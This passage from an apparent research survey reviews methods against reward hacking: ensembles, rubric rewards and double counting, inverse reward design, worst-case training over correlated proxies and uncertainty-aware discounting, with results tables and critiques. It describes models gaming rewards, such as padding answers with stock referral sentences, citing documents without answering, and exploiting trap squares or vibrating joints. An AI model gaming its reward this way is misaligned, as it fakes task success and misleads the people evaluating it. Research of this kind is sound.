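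Some later work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output layers, each producing its own score, and reached about the same gold score as with three separate networks. But sharing so much of the network may make an ensemble less resistant to hacking. *UMM-RM* (2025), in a review of earlier work, reports that ensembles that gave each member its own small set of extra weights inside the network resisted hacking better than ensembles that differed only in the output layer.

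The more recent *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports a less encouraging result. An ensemble raised the language model's true score only from 15.97 to 16.12. On the same task, the model scored 16.51 with the χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues.

### Lists of criteria and double counting

Another way to use more measures is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grading model checks one by one. The reward is usually the sum of the weights of the criteria that a response meets. A rubric gives credit for partial success, and the designer can see which criteria the response met.

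A rubric worked adequately as a reward in the medical experiment described earlier, although a stronger panel of graders rejected a growing share of the newly credited criteria. A response can meet a criterion without serving its purpose. If a rubric rewards saying when to seek emergency care, a model can attach the same list of alarming symptoms to every answer. Yuan and colleagues' model did something similar when it cited the right document without answering the question. Adding criteria prevents some of these failures, but each new criterion is another measure that a model can satisfy superficially.

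Using more criteria also makes double counting more likely. Suppose a medical rubric gives one point each for the right diagnosis, the right dose, advising the patient to see a doctor, recommending professional care, and stating that the answer doesn't replace medical advice. Although the criteria have equal weight, the last three all reward referring the patient to a doctor, so one stock sentence can earn three points, while a correct diagnosis and dose earn two.

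Ensembles avoid this problem by averaging. Five reward models that measure the same thing have the same total weight as one, and their independent errors partly cancel. A rubric designer can do the same by grouping overlapping criteria and splitting a single weight among the criteria in each group.

The groups are harder to find than this suggests. Two criteria that are correlated in ordinary answers may measure the same thing, or they may diverge once a model optimises one of them, as average speed and commute time did on the highway. A designer who deletes one as redundant could delete the one that mattered.

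Another option is to drop criteria at random so that a model can't rely on any one of them, but if the score is a plain sum, this doesn't change which answer scores higher on average. For example, if an empty answer meets six of ten criteria and a useful one meets five, their expected scores on a random half of the rubric are 3 and 2.5.

Requiring a response to pass all of a few randomly chosen criteria has more effect. With three criteria drawn from ten, an answer that meets nine earns the reward 70% of the time, and an answer that meets six earns it 17% of the time. The better answer therefore earns 4.2 times as much reward on average, compared with 1.5 times as much under the plain sum. This discourages padding that meets only some of the criteria, but it favors padding that meets more of them than a good answer does.

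### Treating the stated weights as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps a single reward but changes how the agent interprets it. The agent treats the stated weights as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. A stated weight is therefore informative only if it affected behaviour there.

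Suppose a robot has to reach a target. Its designer sets the reward at −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. Lava gets 0 because the designer's map has no lava. On that map, the robot can reach the target by crossing six squares of dirt or four of grass.

If the designer had valued grass at +1, writing −3 would have sent the robot over the dirt for −6 instead of over the grass for +4. Suppose designers choose between the two numbers with probability proportional to e^(true return). The chance that this designer would write −3 is about 1 in 22,000, so the robot can be almost certain that the designer wanted it to avoid grass. The number for lava had no effect on that map, so the robot learns nothing from it and should consider other values for lava.

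On the robot's new map, a short route crosses two squares of dirt and three of lava, while a detour crosses nine squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for lava.

| Intended value of a lava square | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as written | −2 | −9 |
| −1 | −5 | −9 |
| −5 | −17 | −9 |
| Average | −8 | −9 |
| Worst case | −17 | −9 |

A robot that takes the reward literally crosses the lava. One that maximises the average reward over the three readings also crosses it, because that route scores slightly higher than the detour. A robot that judges each route by the lowest reward it gets under any reading takes the detour. To avoid the lava here, the robot has to be averse to risk as well as recognise the uncertainty.

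Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the combination of inference and cautious planning in a grid world called Lavaland, where it led the robot to avoid lava. In two of the four versions, the designer hadn't given the robot any measure that identified lava, but the robot worked from raw observations and still avoided it.

The result depends on what "cautious" means. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, including taking the worst case for each state separately or for a whole trajectory. Suppose either sand or mud carries a penalty of 10 per square and the other carries none, but the robot doesn't know which. For a route with one square of each, the total penalty is 20 if the robot takes the worst case for each square, and 10 if it takes the worst case for the whole route. A penalty of 20 is too pessimistic, because only one of the two squares can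 carry a penalty.

If lava is harmless, the robot loses 7 points by taking the detour, and it will lose a similar amount by avoiding any other harmless terrain that is new to it. In a place where everything is unfamiliar, a very cautious robot may not move at all.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

Inverse reward design needs a list of plausible readings and some idea of how likely each one is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* replaces the list with the much larger set of all rewards whose correlation with the proxy, under an ordinary policy, equals a chosen number r. The researchers train a policy to do as well as possible under whichever reward in this set gives it the lowest score.

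Any reward in the set consists of a part that follows the proxy and a part unrelated to it. The correlation fixes the size of each part but not what the unrelated part rewards. In the worst case, the unrelated part is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the ordinary one. This gives a lower bound:

gain in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here g is the gain in proxy reward, and χ² is the measure of changed behaviour used in Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.8 in true reward, compared with 0.5 under the earlier bound. If χ² is 4, neither bound guarantees any gain.

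The researchers tested this on the highway, COVID, glucose, tomato and language-model tasks. They also tried a linear version, which assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known measures with weights of zero or more. The table gives the average true reward.

| Case | Ordinary policy | χ² penalty | Worst-case training | Linear version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
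| COVID | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | not run |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | not run |

Worst-case training beat the ordinary policy in every case. It earned less than the χ² penalty on three tasks and more on two, including the COVID task, where the penalised policy did worse than the ordinary one. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the researchers tuned the penalty on the true reward but say they chose r for their own method by its worst-case return.

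Oddly, a designer who cared only about the worst case would have done better to keep the ordinary policy than to use worst-case training. The ordinary policy has no proxy gain and no divergence from itself, so its worst-case gain is exactly 0. The policies from worst-case training had worst-case gains between −0.1 for the language model and −268 on the highway, in standard deviations of the reward under the ordinary policy. The highway figure is still far better than the χ² penalty's −19,600.

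A poor choice of r can lose more true reward than the caution itself does. The researchers trained policies with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, on every task except the language model. In 23 of the 36 combinations of task and r, the policy earned less true reward than the ordinary policy, which is the outcome the method was meant to prevent.

With r set to 0.1, the policy did worse than the ordinary one on all four tasks, although a low r should at least have been safe because it requires few assumptions about the proxy. A perfect optimiser would have avoided this by keeping the ordinary policy, so the problem is probably in the training or in the estimates of how often the policy visits each state.

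The researchers suggest estimating r from a sample of situations in which someone can supply the true reward. If 100 independent samples gave a correlation of 0.5, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63. On the highway, the policy trained with r set to 0.4 did better than the ordinary policy, but those trained with r set to 0.5 or 0.6 did worse. All three values fall within that interval, so 100 samples wouldn't be enough to choose between them.

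The set also doesn't constrain the reward in situations that the ordinary policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't cover them. The adversary can make the reward there arbitrarily low, so a policy trained this way has to avoid anything new, including improvements that the ordinary policy never tried.

### Discounting rewards that are in dispute

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, a preprint, uses disagreement to reduce the reward and doesn't define a set of possible rewards. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value and also receives reward ratings from three annotators. With the settings used in the experiments, it scores an action as

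average value / (1 + spread of the estimates + spread of the ratings).

An action valued at 8 with both spreads at 1 scores 2.7. A better understood action, valued at 4 with both spreads at 0.1, scores 3.3, so the agent prefers it.

In the main experiment, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to a goal worth 10 points. Trap squares along the way give 4 points, but the true objective penalises visiting them. In the last 100 episodes, a standard algorithm visited the traps about 4,290 times, and the discounted agent visited them 274 times.

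In Singha's test on a smaller grid, the baseline made 16 trap visits. That number fell to 4 with a discount for disagreement between the value estimates, to 9 with a discount for disagreement between the annotators, and to about 0 with both discounts. Measuring the disagreement without discounting for it left 13.5 visits, so the benefit came mainly from the discount.

This is weak evidence about real feedback, because the annotators were simulated. One of them gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the experiment marked the traps with the signal the method is designed to detect. If real annotators all liked a trap, their ratings would show no disagreement. The value estimates might still differ, but they can also share errors.

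Some of the reported numbers also conflict. On the smaller grid, the agent's observed return is 9.1 and its true return is −4.0, but the preprint gives the gap between them as 3.2 when it should be 13.1. An agent would get −4.0 by wandering for all 40 permitted steps, losing 0.1 points per step, without reaching the goal or a trap. An observed return of 9.1 fits an agent that reaches the goal in about ten steps, so it is unclear whether the agent learned to do the task or only to avoid the traps.

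The formula also has a fault when values are negative, because dividing a negative value by a larger number raises the score. An action valued at −4 with a total spread of 3 scores −1, which beats an action valued at −2 with no spread. Singha's proof that the score behaves sensibly assumes that values aren't negative, but an agent that is penalized for every step will often have negative values.

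On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the discounted agent settled at a return of about 110, while standard algorithms reached about 350. Singha attributes the higher returns to exploits such as vibrating joints. Singha set 110 as the mark of stable walking by training a separate policy with a penalty on joint acceleration. But better walking could also raise the return, so the difference alone doesn't show how much was gaming. Training the discounted agent took two to three times as much computation as training with a single value estimate.

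### When the true objective isn't among the possibilities

Caution over a set of rewards protects the designer only if the set contains the true objective or something close to it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, suppose the designers know that revenue and engagement quality matter but not how to weight them. They train the agent for the worst case over every possible weighting, so it maximises whichever of the two is lower.

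It reaches the same result as the plain sum, with nothing on diversity or well-being and a utility of 14.1. If the designers consider every weighting of all four attributes, the same rule gives 5 on each and the highest possible utility, 20. Being unsure about the weights therefore did not help the attributes that were missing from the list.

Inverse reward design has the same limit, because if an agent starts by giving the true reward a probability of zero, no evidence will raise it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not be one the designer could have written, as long as the agent can assign probabilities to possible true rewards and update them. The Lavaland robot could be wary of lava, which nobody had named, because it looked different from dirt, but the robot would have had no reason to avoid a danger that looked exactly like dirt.

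In the linear version of worst-case training, the guarantee of an improvement depended on having the right list of measures. When the researchers considered only weightings of the measures in the proxy, the worst-case gain was positive, at 0.20 on the highway and 0.65 in the COVID task. After they switched to the measures in the true reward, including commute time and political cost, the worst-case gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

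The general version doesn't rely on such a list, and the same change hardly affected its results, which stayed at −0.06 and −1.11. In the COVID task, though, the linear version still had the better worst case after the change and earned more true reward, so an incomplete list of measures was more useful there than no list.
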